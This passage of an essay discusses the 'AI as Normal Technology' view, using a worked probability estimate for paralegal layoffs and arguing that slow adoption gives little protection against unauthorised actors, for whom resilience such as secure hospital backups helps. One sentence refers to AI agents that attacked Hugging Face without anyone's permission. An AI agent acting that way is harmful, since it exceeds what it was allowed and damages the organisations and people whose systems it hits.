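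Two of the three had taken a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expected people to read "normal" as "unimportant", and gave electricity and the internet as examples of normal technologies that changed the world, though neither did so in a year.

For some risks, slow change makes a large difference to the calculation. AI can't put most paralegals out of work unless law firms adopt it, so

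chance of mass layoffs = chance that AI can do the work × chance that firms adopt it if it can × chance that they then cut jobs

Suppose somebody puts these three probabilities at 80, 25 and 50 per cent for the next five years. Their product is 10 per cent, although she is fairly sure that AI will be able to do the work. Her low figure is therefore not a sign of capability denial.

Slow institutional change gives much less protection against people or AI agents who act without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need a hospital or law firm to adopt them first. Slow institutions may increase this risk, because a hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI tool may also take years to fix its computer security.

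Kapoor and colleagues want governments to use many defences against AI's risks, of which training AI to behave well is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They have also just founded an organisation to study what slows AI's effects, so they have a professional interest in the obstacles being important. But a hospital benefits from secure backups of its records whether an attack comes from a highly capable AI, a mediocre one or a person, so its managers can buy them without first settling what AI can do.
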